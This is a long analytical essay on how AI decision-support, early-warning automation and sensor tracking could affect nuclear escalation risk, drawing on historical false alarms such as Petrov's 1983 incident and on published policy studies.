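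Knight's staff had more time to react than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Disconnecting the system would have stopped the losses, but the firm had no clear guidance on when to do so. Officers in a crisis would find that decision even harder, because switching off a malfunctioning defence system could leave their forces exposed to a real attack.

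### Tight coupling and the limits of testing

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are inherently prone to such disasters. He called them "normal accidents" because they follow from how a system is built, not because they happen often. Chin (2025) applies the theory to AI in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, arguing that small failures in a complex and tightly coupled system can interact in unforeseen ways and end in catastrophe, even when each part appears to work as intended.

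Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack between them, so a problem spreads before anyone can isolate it. In 2010 the arbitrageurs' programs coupled the futures market to the stock market, and the five-second pause briefly loosened the coupling between buyers and sellers of the E-mini. Two rival armed forces can become tightly coupled without sharing a network or code if one side's sensors feed software that moves its forces, and the other side's sensors and software react to those movements.

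Neither side can predict how the two systems will behave together from tests of its own software alone. The simple model gave both sides the same g. Suppose instead that side A answers each move with a times its intensity and side B with b times. One full round of moves then multiplies the intensity by a × b. If a is 1.2 and b is 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the exchange slowly dies out, but if b is 0.9, the product is 1.08 and the exchange intensifies. Side A's engineers can measure a, but the outcome also depends on b, which is a military secret.

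They could build a mock-up of the enemy's system from intelligence reports, but the real one might differ, and the enemy could change it during the war. Similarly, Wang and Saxena point out that common security benchmarks for AI agents score whether one agent completes or refuses one task, but don't measure what its action leads other agents to do.

Testing can still catch gross overreactions. In Johnson's scenario, an American bomber flight leads to a nuclear strike in two further moves. If that counts as a hundredfold rise, each reply must be ten times as intense as the move before it. Developers should be alarmed by a system that recommends a tenfold response, whatever system the enemy has built. A system with a g of 1.2 would be much harder to catch, because a slightly firmer reply looks like ordinary military prudence. The scenario therefore illustrates bad advice better than it illustrates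 a rapid exchange between systems that both seem reasonable.

### How far the market comparison holds

War lacks most of the arrangements that limited the damage in 2010. Every E-mini trade passed through one exchange, which could stop all trading at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* points out that the exchange, rather than the traders, operates the circuit breaker, and that combat has no such central authority. Proposals for military equivalents have to address this problem. Markets also have regulators who can punish carelessness. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their trading systems.

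Exchanges could also cancel some of the most extreme trades made during the 2010 flash crash, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. Prices recovered because the companies were worth about as much at 3:08 p.m. as they had been at 2:32, which gave buyers a reason to return. An attack on Guam would do real damage, and the United States would have a reason to hit back even if its leaders learned that a machine's mistake had prompted the attack.

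Markets have had many crashes to learn from, but nuclear powers can't refine their safeguards by repeatedly seeing them fail. Exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987 and added breakers for individual stocks after 2010. Even these have gaps. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the trading pause that American exchanges now use never started in 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents. The rule compares a stock's price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' sales were spread out enough to pull that average down too.

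After a war, two enemies would also find it harder to establish what had happened than investigators of the 2010 crash did, because they would be unlikely to pool their records. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of the time, price, buyer and seller of each E-mini trade, yet they report a dispute over something as basic as how the mutual fund's program sold its contracts. The market data firm Nanex argued that the program never placed orders for immediate execution at the available price, while two other researchers found that half its orders were of that type. This difficulty makes the bafflement at the end of Johnson's story somewhat more believable, although investigators did work out the broad sequence of the 2010 crash.

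Other differences make a runaway war less likely than a runaway market. A program can sell a contract in a fraction of a second, but weapons have to move, and a bomber needs hours to cross an ocean, so two air forces couldn't exchange 26 moves in five minutes. Cyberattacks, electronic jamming, missile defences and changes in alert status can happen much faster, as can recommendations from decision-support systems. The fastest part of a flash war would therefore probably be signals, warnings and advice, with slower weapons following.

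Military forces also respond to events differently from trading programs. Many trading algorithms react continuously to the price without accounting for how their own orders will affect it or other traders. Soldiers work under rules of engagement, which specify when they may use force and can reserve the most serious steps for senior commanders. A minor incident may therefore produce no military response. But thresholds can also cause sudden escalation when one is crossed. In Johnson's scenario, Beijing loses control soon after events cross a line it had set in advance.

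Above all, either government in a war between two countries can try to break the cycle by responding less strongly than it was provoked, whereas no single trader in 2010 could have persuaded thousands of others to stop selling. Restraint is dangerous, though, if the other side uses the delay to attack. *Preventing a flash war* compares the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting aggressively whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Leaders also have to recognise that they are in a cycle. Holding back will look like a mistake if they read each enemy move as proof of hostile intent, when it is partly a reply to what their own forces did a moment earlier.

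## Warning time and false alarms

A warhead launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, however quickly software exchanges signals and advice. A president who wants to launch on warning must do so within that time. Most of it is spent finding out what is happening and passing on orders, which leaves little time to discover that an alarm is false.

### How the minutes are spent

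Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, drew up a timetable for an American response to missiles launched from Russia.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a rocket |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | Officials notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
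| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15 |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
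| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president has seven minutes to deliberate, and radar confirmation may arrive with only two minutes left. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best to weigh options. Both figures are estimates, because nobody has carried out the process under a real attack. The president may also have less help than the plan assumes. According to Blair, some senior advisers fail to join the call in time during exercises and real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

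Only the silo-based missiles require a decision this fast. In Blair's timetable, American submarines start firing at about minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers based in the United States take at least eight hours. A president who waited could therefore still retaliate if the command system survived. A Carter administration critique published by the National Security Archive (2019) accepted that a president could decide within minutes but said "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

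Defenders of the option to launch promptly say it doesn't limit the president, who can always choose to wait. They also argue, according to the Congressional Research Service, that a president would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That is plausible in peacetime but less so during a crisis.

### What submarines and hypersonic missiles change

A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about 15 minutes. Blair's timetable allows ten minutes before the president starts to deliberate and five between the decision and the first launch, so a 15-minute flight leaves no time to deliberate unless officials skip steps. In October 1979 the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, to say that a warning system had detected a submarine missile launch off Oregon, but it was a false alarm. According to the National Security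 Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said afterwards that the call had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

Submarine-launched missiles can also fly on depressed trajectories, which are lower and flatter than the usual arc. Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that these flights could take only about as long as bombers need to escape or land-based missiles need to launch.

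Russian leaders have less time than American ones. Postol (2022) estimated that their radars would give them seven or eight minutes' warning of American submarine missiles, a quarter to a third of the warning available in Washington. China is building a system that would let it launch on warning too. The Pentagon assesses that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes (Korda, 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). Ground radars can probably then corroborate the alert.

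Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, save only a few minutes over intercontinental distances, despite their reputation for destroying warning time. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a vehicle that is launched by a rocket and then glides to its target. A glider that started at 6 km per second lost half its speed to air resistance over 6,000 km. It took longer to travel between continents than a comparable ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, and it became so hot that existing satellites could detect it for most of the flight.

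Breaking Defense (2021) objected that Tracy and Wright had relied on an old experimental glider that never completed a full test flight. It also argued that these weapons are attractive mainly because they can dodge missile defences, not because they are fast. Even so, the reported flight time from Russia to the United States was only about five minutes shorter than a standard intercontinental missile's.

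Gliders may do more to delay detection by the second sensor. A ballistic missile climbs far above the atmosphere, where a distant ground radar can detect it. A glider at a height of 40 km stays below the horizon until it is roughly 700 to 800 km from the radar, and at 3 km per second it covers that distance in about four minutes. The satellites would still detect the launch at once, but unless the glider passed near a radar on the way, independent confirmation could come too late to launch the silo-based missiles.

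### Fast decisions and slow weapons

One objection to the idea of a nuclear flash war rests on these flight times. If the enemy's missiles take 15 or 30 minutes to arrive, a state gains little by deciding in seconds, unless doing so saves more of its forces or makes retaliation more effective. Waiting also allows time for data from more sensors. A state facing a limited strike has good reason to slow down, and an enemy planning an all-out strike would probably have to make large preparations that others could notice. On this view, machine-speed escalation is more likely in cyberattacks, electronic jamming and short-range combat, where weapons can take effect before people decide how to respond.

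The objection is convincing about the launch decision. But the crisis leading up to that decision can unfold quickly, as it does in Johnson's Taiwan Strait scenario. If a satellite warning of a launch came at the end of such a crisis, the president would have the usual few minutes to judge it, but would already believe that war was close.

In November 1983 this earlier stage took days. Soviet forces raised their readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Chatham House, a London research institute, recounts how Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised his commander not to respond in kind, because the evidence was insufficient. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders really expected an attack. Perroots later said he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the full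 scale of the alert. He had time to watch and wait, but would not have if software had raised American readiness automatically.

### The argument that AI buys time

Automation could also slow a crisis down. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argued that machines could process warning data and carry orders to the forces faster, giving leaders more time to weigh the evidence. Software could also help operators sort real threats from false ones and keep communications working under attack.

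Agahi gives more recent examples. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. If these programs worked, many false alarms would never reach a senior officer, which may help more than giving the officer an extra minute to assess them.

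Blair's timetable gives a rough idea of how many minutes AI could save. The satellite detects the launch at minute 1, and the warning teams report at minute 4. If software did all the work between the two instantly, the president would gain three minutes, doubling Lewis's upper estimate. But the next five minutes are spent reaching people by telephone, and software cannot enable radar to detect a missile that is still below the horizon. More of the saving would have to come from sending the launch order faster. Horowitz and colleagues warn that fewer steps between an order and a launch can also mean fewer safeguards against an accident.

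The Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if a nuclear strike had killed the leadership. Former Soviet officers told interviewers that it was meant to relieve their leaders of the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, since retaliation would follow even if they waited and died.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

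Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's new missile-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red screen indicated a missile launch from the United States. The system then reported four more. Relations between the superpowers were already very poor. Soviet leaders had feared an American first strike for years, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

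Petrov's first check made the alarm look more convincing because readings from other Oko satellites matched it, according to Chatham House. The console also rated the warning at the highest level of reliability, which Petrov found suspicious because he thought the system could not technically be so certain under those conditions. Poor weather prevented his staff from visually confirming the reported launches.

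Petrov had several other reasons for doubt. Physics Today reports that the main one was that the system showed only five missiles, while he expected a real American attack to be large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. All five also seemed to come from a single base. Ground radars, which he trusted more than the satellites, showed nothing, although they could not have detected the missiles until some minutes after launch. Petrov was also an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the satellite system's main computer, and he knew the system had faults.

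Stanislav Petrov reported the alarm as a malfunction in under five minutes, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected off cloud tops. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

Petrov's judgment was good, but nobody can know whether he prevented a war. If he had reported an attack, war would still have required his superiors, the general staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to act on the report while the radars showed nothing. Accounts also differ on whether the warning had to go through him. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* states that an alert had already gone to the general staff automatically, and Chatham House treats the point as unsettled.

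Horowitz and colleagues criticise how the system presented its warning. The satellite had measured a flash, but the screen showed "launch" and "missile strike", and such wording encourages automation bias. Showing "flash" would have left the interpretation to Petrov, though it would have added a step. Depp and Scharre (2024) make the same point about AI that watches missile bases. If it recognises a missile being fuelled, it should report "fueling" and not "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion about the enemy's intent.

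### The American alarms and the Norwegian rocket

Petrov's main reason for doubt would not have applied on the night of 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a huge Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software simulating such an attack had somehow fed data to the live display. Press reports blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

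The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, because both took their data from NORAD. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's flying command post, without the president on board. Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were on their way. In a second call he said there were 2,200. Robert Gates, who then worked for Brzezinski, wrote in his memoir that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes to dismiss the alarm.

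In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip caused two more alarms. NORAD regularly sent messages that gave the number of incoming missiles as "000", and the fault replaced some of the zeros with 2s. First 2 and then 200 submarine missiles appeared to be coming, and bomber crews started their engines. Once again the satellites and radars showed nothing, and commanders called off the alert. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect other malfunctions but trusted "human safeguards" to stop anything irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan, however, argued that officials might have gone much further if US-Soviet relations had been worse or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the fault.

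Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. An official hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones, but would not rule out such a chain reaction.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators mistook it for a Trident missile from an American submarine. The sensors had worked properly. Norway had written to neighbouring governments in advance, but it is not known whether the letter reached the right people in Moscow. Many accounts say President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase within minutes, but Chatham House finds it unclear when he became involved, and he may have heard only afterwards. A second type of sensor could have confirmed that a rocket was in the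 air, but the operators needed its trajectory or the letter to recognise their mistake.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

Machine-learning systems find patterns in examples, which are plentiful for some warning tasks. States test missiles and launch satellites regularly, so engineers can train software on real infrared plumes and radar tracks. But there are no examples of a large nuclear attack, let alone one disguised with jamming and decoys. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on the signs that would reliably precede a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Developers therefore have to use simulated attacks to train a system to recognise a real one.

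A warning system trained on simulations will learn to dismiss an alert of five missiles if the simulations' designers share Petrov's belief that a first strike must be enormous. That would be dangerous if an enemy ever fired five. The system would also be most confident when real data resembled its simulations, so it might have been highly confident in the false alarm of 1979, when NORAD's screens showed simulated data.

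Signs that a state is preparing to attack are even more ambiguous than signs of incoming missiles. A state moves launchers and raises its alert level when it is preparing to strike first, but also when it fears being struck. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that machine learning could at best indicate that something is outside the normal range, but in a crisis almost everything is outside that range.

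Operating a warning system for years shows how often it gives false alarms in peacetime, but nobody can measure, even with tests, what share of real attacks it would detect.

### What an alarm is worth

A sensor might detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm only once in 10,000 checks. Even then, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior.

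Suppose the prior probability of an attack is one in a million at each check. A billion checks would include 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them but also give about 100,000 false alarms. Since 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, an alarm means about a 1% chance of attack.

Now suppose a crisis raises the prior to one in a thousand. A billion checks would include a million attacks. The sensor would detect 990,000 of them and still produce about 100,000 false alarms, so an alarm from the same sensor would now mean a 91% chance of attack.

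A shorter method uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The odds after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900. If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, its alarm multiplies the odds by 9,900 again. If the second sensor has had time to detect any missiles and shows none, the odds fall to about a hundredth of what they were after the first alarm.

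| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After alarms from two independent sensors | After one alarm, if the second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 99% | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 | 50% | 99.99% | 1% |
| One in a thousand | 91% | More than 99.99% | 9% |

The last column shows why the silent sensors in 1979 and 1980 were so valuable, and why it matters if a glider delays the radar's report. Without that report, a president in a crisis faces a 91% chance of attack instead of 9%.

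Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles works in the same way. Suppose half of all malfunctions show only a handful of missiles, but only one real first strike in a hundred would start so small. Seeing five missiles would then reduce the estimated chance of attack from 91% to about 17%. A display of 2,200 missiles would raise the estimate, even if a computer test had produced it.

All this depends on the second sensor being independent of the first. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, and the prior probability of attack is one in a million, two alarms mean a 2% chance of attack, barely more than after a single alarm. Even if the second sensor repeats only one false alarm in a hundred, two alarms mean a chance of about 50%, far below the 99% for independent sensors. A second sensor that shares all the first one's errors adds no evidence. The matching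 Oko satellites in 1983 and the matching command-centre screens in 1979 were therefore much weaker evidence than they seemed.

Depp and Scharre suggest extending the rule of two independent sensors to software by using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. This would guard against a flaw in one system, but it would help less if both sets of training data came from the same intelligence agency's idea of how an attack would look.

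### When a threat assessment raises the prior

A false alarm is most dangerous during a crisis, but a good sensor should rarely give one then. If the imaginary sensor checks once an hour, it gives a false alarm about every fourteen months, so the chance of one during a ten-day crisis is about 2%. But the example assumes a grave crisis, because a prior of one in a thousand every hour adds up to a 21% chance of attack over ten days.

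An AI threat assessment could make leaders believe they were in such a crisis when they were not. Suppose a decision-support system detects that the enemy is moving launchers and sending more messages, and raises its estimate of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand. Suppose also that, as in Johnson's scenario, the enemy is only reacting to a show of force, and the original estimate was right. Then sunlight reflecting off a cloud or a failed chip triggers a false alarm. Given the alarm, the real chance of attack is 1%, but anyone who trusts the assessment will calculate 91%. The alarm will seem to confirm the software's prediction from a separate source, but it is a routine error that officers would probably have dismissed on a quiet day.

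The error is worse if the assessment already includes the alarm. Starting from one in a million, a system that takes in the sensor's report would correctly raise its estimate to 1%. An officer who doesn't know the alarm is already included might treat the 1% as the prior and count the same alarm again, which gives 99%. One faulty reading would then have the same effect as reports from two independent sensors. A tool that combines many sources into a single score makes this mistake easy unless it also shows which sources produced the score.

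Soviet intelligence had a crude forerunner of such a system. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to show when Soviet leaders needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that fitted their leaders' fear of an American attack, and the program turned these reports into numbers that seemed to confirm the fear. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them readier to believe the numbers.

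The same kind of tool could also calm a crisis. If it showed that the enemy's launchers had moved two hours after an American bomber took off, leaders would have a reason to keep their prior probability of an attack low. Horowitz and colleagues expect much to depend on which mistake a government fears more. They report that American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack that could disarm them. But according to a Nautilus Institute study of a Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, the command accepts possible false warnings of regional attacks in exchange for earlier alerts.

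If engineers retuned the imaginary sensor to catch 99.9% of attacks, but it then gave a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, it would miss a tenth as many attacks as before and raise ten times as many false alarms. At one check an hour, a false alarm would come about every six weeks. A government confident that it could retaliate after an attack has less reason to accept that tradeoff, because a missed warning would not leave it disarmed.

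## Routes from cyber, space and conventional operations to nuclear forces

Leaders can fear a nuclear attack even when every warning sensor works properly. A conventional strike on a radar, a spy's software in a military network or a forged video may be enough to cause this fear. They see only part of what has happened, guess at its purpose and respond to their guess.

### Satellites and radars with two jobs

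Suppose China and the United States are fighting a conventional war over Taiwan. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also detect conventional ones and help regional missile defences shoot them down. A Chinese commander who wants China's conventional missiles to get through therefore has good reason to disable the satellites. Officials in Washington would know that China had attacked their nuclear warning system, but not why. They might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and raise the readiness of American nuclear forces. Chinese leaders would then have to interpret that change.

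*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes this danger and a similar one for China. Some of China's regional missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. American forces might attack them to protect bases and ships, and Beijing could mistake this for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls such strikes "incidental attacks", because the damage to nuclear command is a side effect of trying to win the conventional war. Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives four reasons why the risk is growing. More conventional weapons can reach command systems, and those systems increasingly serve both kinds of forces. The United States has also cut back on spare systems to save money, and all three major powers are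 developing plans to attack such command systems in a conventional war.

New weapons can draw a sensor used only for nuclear warning into conventional fighting. Russia's early-warning satellites may so far have had no role in such fighting. But Acton argues that if the United States deployed long-range conventional gliders, those satellites would probably be the best existing means of detecting the gliders' launch. American commanders would then have a reason to attack satellites they would previously have left alone.

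His earlier article, *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), described two ways in which an incidental attack could lead to nuclear war. "Misinterpreted warning" occurs when the victim mistakes a conventional operation for nuclear preparations, as in the Taiwan example. The "damage-limitation window" can arise even when a government understands exactly why the enemy attacked its satellites. The government may fear that further losses will leave it unable to limit the damage if nuclear war comes later, which gives it a reason to act while it still can. A telephone call that might correct a misinterpreted warning wouldn't remove this fear, because the satellites would still be lost.

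A recent war shows how tempting these targets are. In March 2026 Iran attacked American missile-defence radars in the Middle East, as The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reported. The radars guide interceptors that can destroy Iran's most capable missiles, so Iran had an ordinary military reason to attack them. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so Washington had no reason to interpret the attacks as the start of a nuclear strike. This case therefore does not test the second half of Acton's argument, about how a victim would interpret such an attack by a nuclear power.

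Large groups of small satellites could make incidental attacks less harmful. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a network like SpaceX's Starlink, which has thousands of satellites in low orbit, could back up the few large satellites that carry messages to American nuclear forces. An enemy would struggle to destroy enough small satellites to disrupt the network. But *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, reports that Russian military thinkers already consider Starlink a legitimate target because it supplies battlefield intelligence. If nuclear orders also travelled through Starlink, each attack on the network would do less damage to nuclear command, but nuclear command would be exposed to many more attacks.

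Beliefs about escalation affect how a government would interpret cyber, space and conventional operations. In the Carnegie study *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write that politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger because they assume escalation is always deliberate. If an officer who assumes this learns of an attack on a warning radar, he or she will look for the plan behind it.

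None of this requires AI, though AI could make incidental attacks more likely. Military staff normally check whether a proposed target also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warns that software trained on incomplete data might give too little weight to a target's nuclear role when it draws up options. If a commander then passed the plan to autonomous weapons, the people responsible for each stage might assume that the check had been made at another.

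### Searching for missiles that survive by hiding

Truck-mounted missiles and submarines can retaliate after a nuclear attack because the enemy doesn't know where they are. AI could help the enemy find them by sorting through satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals. A state that saw reconnaissance drones near its bases, or heard its rival boast of better tracking, might infer that it could soon lose its ability to retaliate. It could respond by sending its launchers into the field or preparing to fire them sooner, and its rival might see either step as preparation for an attack.

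Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, concluded from three RAND workshops that a system for tracking mobile missiles could be more dangerous if it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty" than if it works perfectly. Russia had planned to rely on mobile missiles but went back to investing in large missiles in silos. Geist and Lohn think it did so because its leaders worried that the mobile ones were becoming vulnerable. Silos are easy to find, so Russia would be under pressure to launch these missiles before an attack landed.

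An attacker who knows exactly where a mobile launcher is may still fail to destroy it, because the launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight. In RAND's calculations, an attacker firing from a submarine ten minutes away would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it. Conventional weapons fired from even closer might be enough, which would make a threat to attack more believable.

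The attacker would therefore have to bring forces close to the launchers, where the victim would probably notice them. Geist and Lohn add that the opportunity to strike would last only minutes. The attacker would be under pressure to use it, and the victim would be under pressure to fire before losing its missiles. The Arms Control Association suggests that a reconnaissance drone could malfunction at this point and damage a launcher, which the victim might mistake for the start of the attack.

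### How well the searching works

Satellites have become much better and cheaper, but their cameras still need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold for about 30% of hours over land. They used a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time.

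Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile missiles would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small ones for $5–10 million each. Each covers much less ground, but hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface continuously. FPRI reports that commercial radar satellites greatly alarm Russian analysts because they can defeat the camouflage on which Russian forces have long relied.

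Recognising a launcher in the images is harder. The US Air Force tested an experimental program that identified missiles well until the angle of the sensor changed. It was then right about 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even far more accurate software, which mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers, could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies a million other vehicles for each launcher. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to make recognition harder by developing a missile carrier that looked exactly like a common lorry.

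The attacker also has to succeed against nearly every weapon at once. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, five launchers will survive, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6%. Raising the success rate to 99% still leaves a 63% chance that at least one survives.

Israel's campaign against Iran's mobile launchers is the closest recent test, and CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* uses such attacks to illustrate China's worries. But any launchers that Israel missed could fire only conventional missiles, whereas an attacker who missed five Chinese launchers might lose several cities to nuclear missiles.

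The evidence on submarines is more reassuring. Asia Times reported that Chinese articles claimed an AI-assisted system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the British defence institute RUSI, replied that this would require layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies expected to expose submarines and found that only AI processing of sound from underwater microphones could improve detection. He expects gradual gains and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

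The size of the ocean supports his view. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and remain within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a magnetic sensor that could detect a submarine 5 km away, which is farther than current sensors can reliably detect one at sea. Even with such sensors, scanning the whole area once a day would take 10,000 drones flying continuously, about as many as the commercial airliners in the air at any moment.

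Some submarines are safer than others. CSIS describes China's as far noisier than American and Russian ones, and expects that in a crisis they would have to stay in protected waters, out of missile range of most of the United States. China therefore depends heavily on its mobile land-based missiles, which the Arms Control Association expects to become vulnerable before submarines do. In a Taiwan crisis, Beijing would have more reason to fear AI tracking than any other government.

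### Geist's case for the hider

Edward Geist later argued that AI may do more to help the side that is hiding than the side that is searching. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, offers two reasons why more sensors won't give a commander a complete view of the battlefield.

Some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. A computer needs a theory of which data to ignore, and it can't get one from more data of the same doubtful quality. The number of possible interpretations can also grow faster than computing power. If 30 objects on a screen could each be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a billion combinations, and ten more objects multiply that by about a thousand. Lin adds that this is a worst case, and that approximate answers may be good enough if the system's designers understand the problem.

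The hider also benefits from knowing its own equipment. It can test decoys against copies of its own launchers, while the searcher has to guess what they look like and may never see the best decoys before a war. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's proposed "fog-of-war machines", which would combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Fetter and Sankaran think deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one would be fairly cheap.

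Geist makes a strong case that AI will not soon make a disarming strike safe, but deception does less to prevent a war that starts through misunderstanding. A government can't be sure that its decoys have fooled the enemy, so it may still fear for its missiles. Deception also undermines evidence that might calm a crisis. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* notes that satellite images can ease fears of an imminent attack, but this works only if the other side believes them. A state that sends out false signals to protect its launchers makes it harder to prove that they are still at their bases.

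Governments' beliefs about tracking may change faster than the technology. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods", when people overrate a new technology, and later "trust gaps", when they underrate it. He also stresses that nobody yet has enough evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability. He argues that a state is more likely to take risks with AI if it doubts it could retaliate after an attack.

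### Spies and saboteurs in the same network

A spy inside a command network could often disrupt it too, so defenders who find an intruder can't tell espionage from preparation for sabotage. Fetter and Sankaran warn that leaders in a crisis could assume it is sabotage. Those leaders might move bombers to other airfields, or give local commanders more freedom to act if they lose contact with headquarters. Both steps protect the force, but the enemy could see them as preparation for war.

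Past events give leaders some reason for suspicion. In 2007 Israel reportedly hacked Syria's air defences, then bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor without losing an aircraft. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which an outsider could have sent launch orders to American missile submarines.

The spying government would find it hard to calm these fears, because it would have to admit to the intrusion and the victim couldn't verify a promise that the spies were only listening. The government may also have intended the intrusion as a warning. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* argues that limited or reversible attacks on command systems are attractive early in a crisis because they show a willingness to take risks without the public noticing. The attacker may consider such an attack restrained, but the victim can't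 tell where it will stop.

Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyber weapons would persuade a government to start a nuclear war, because nobody can reliably test them against the enemy's systems in peacetime. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled modems on the ViaSat satellite network, but Ukraine still mounted a strong defence. None of the more than 100 later cyberattacks on satellite systems in that war was as sophisticated. This is good evidence that an attacker can't count on cyber weapons, but a government that fears sabotage may act on that fear whether or not the sabotage would have worked.

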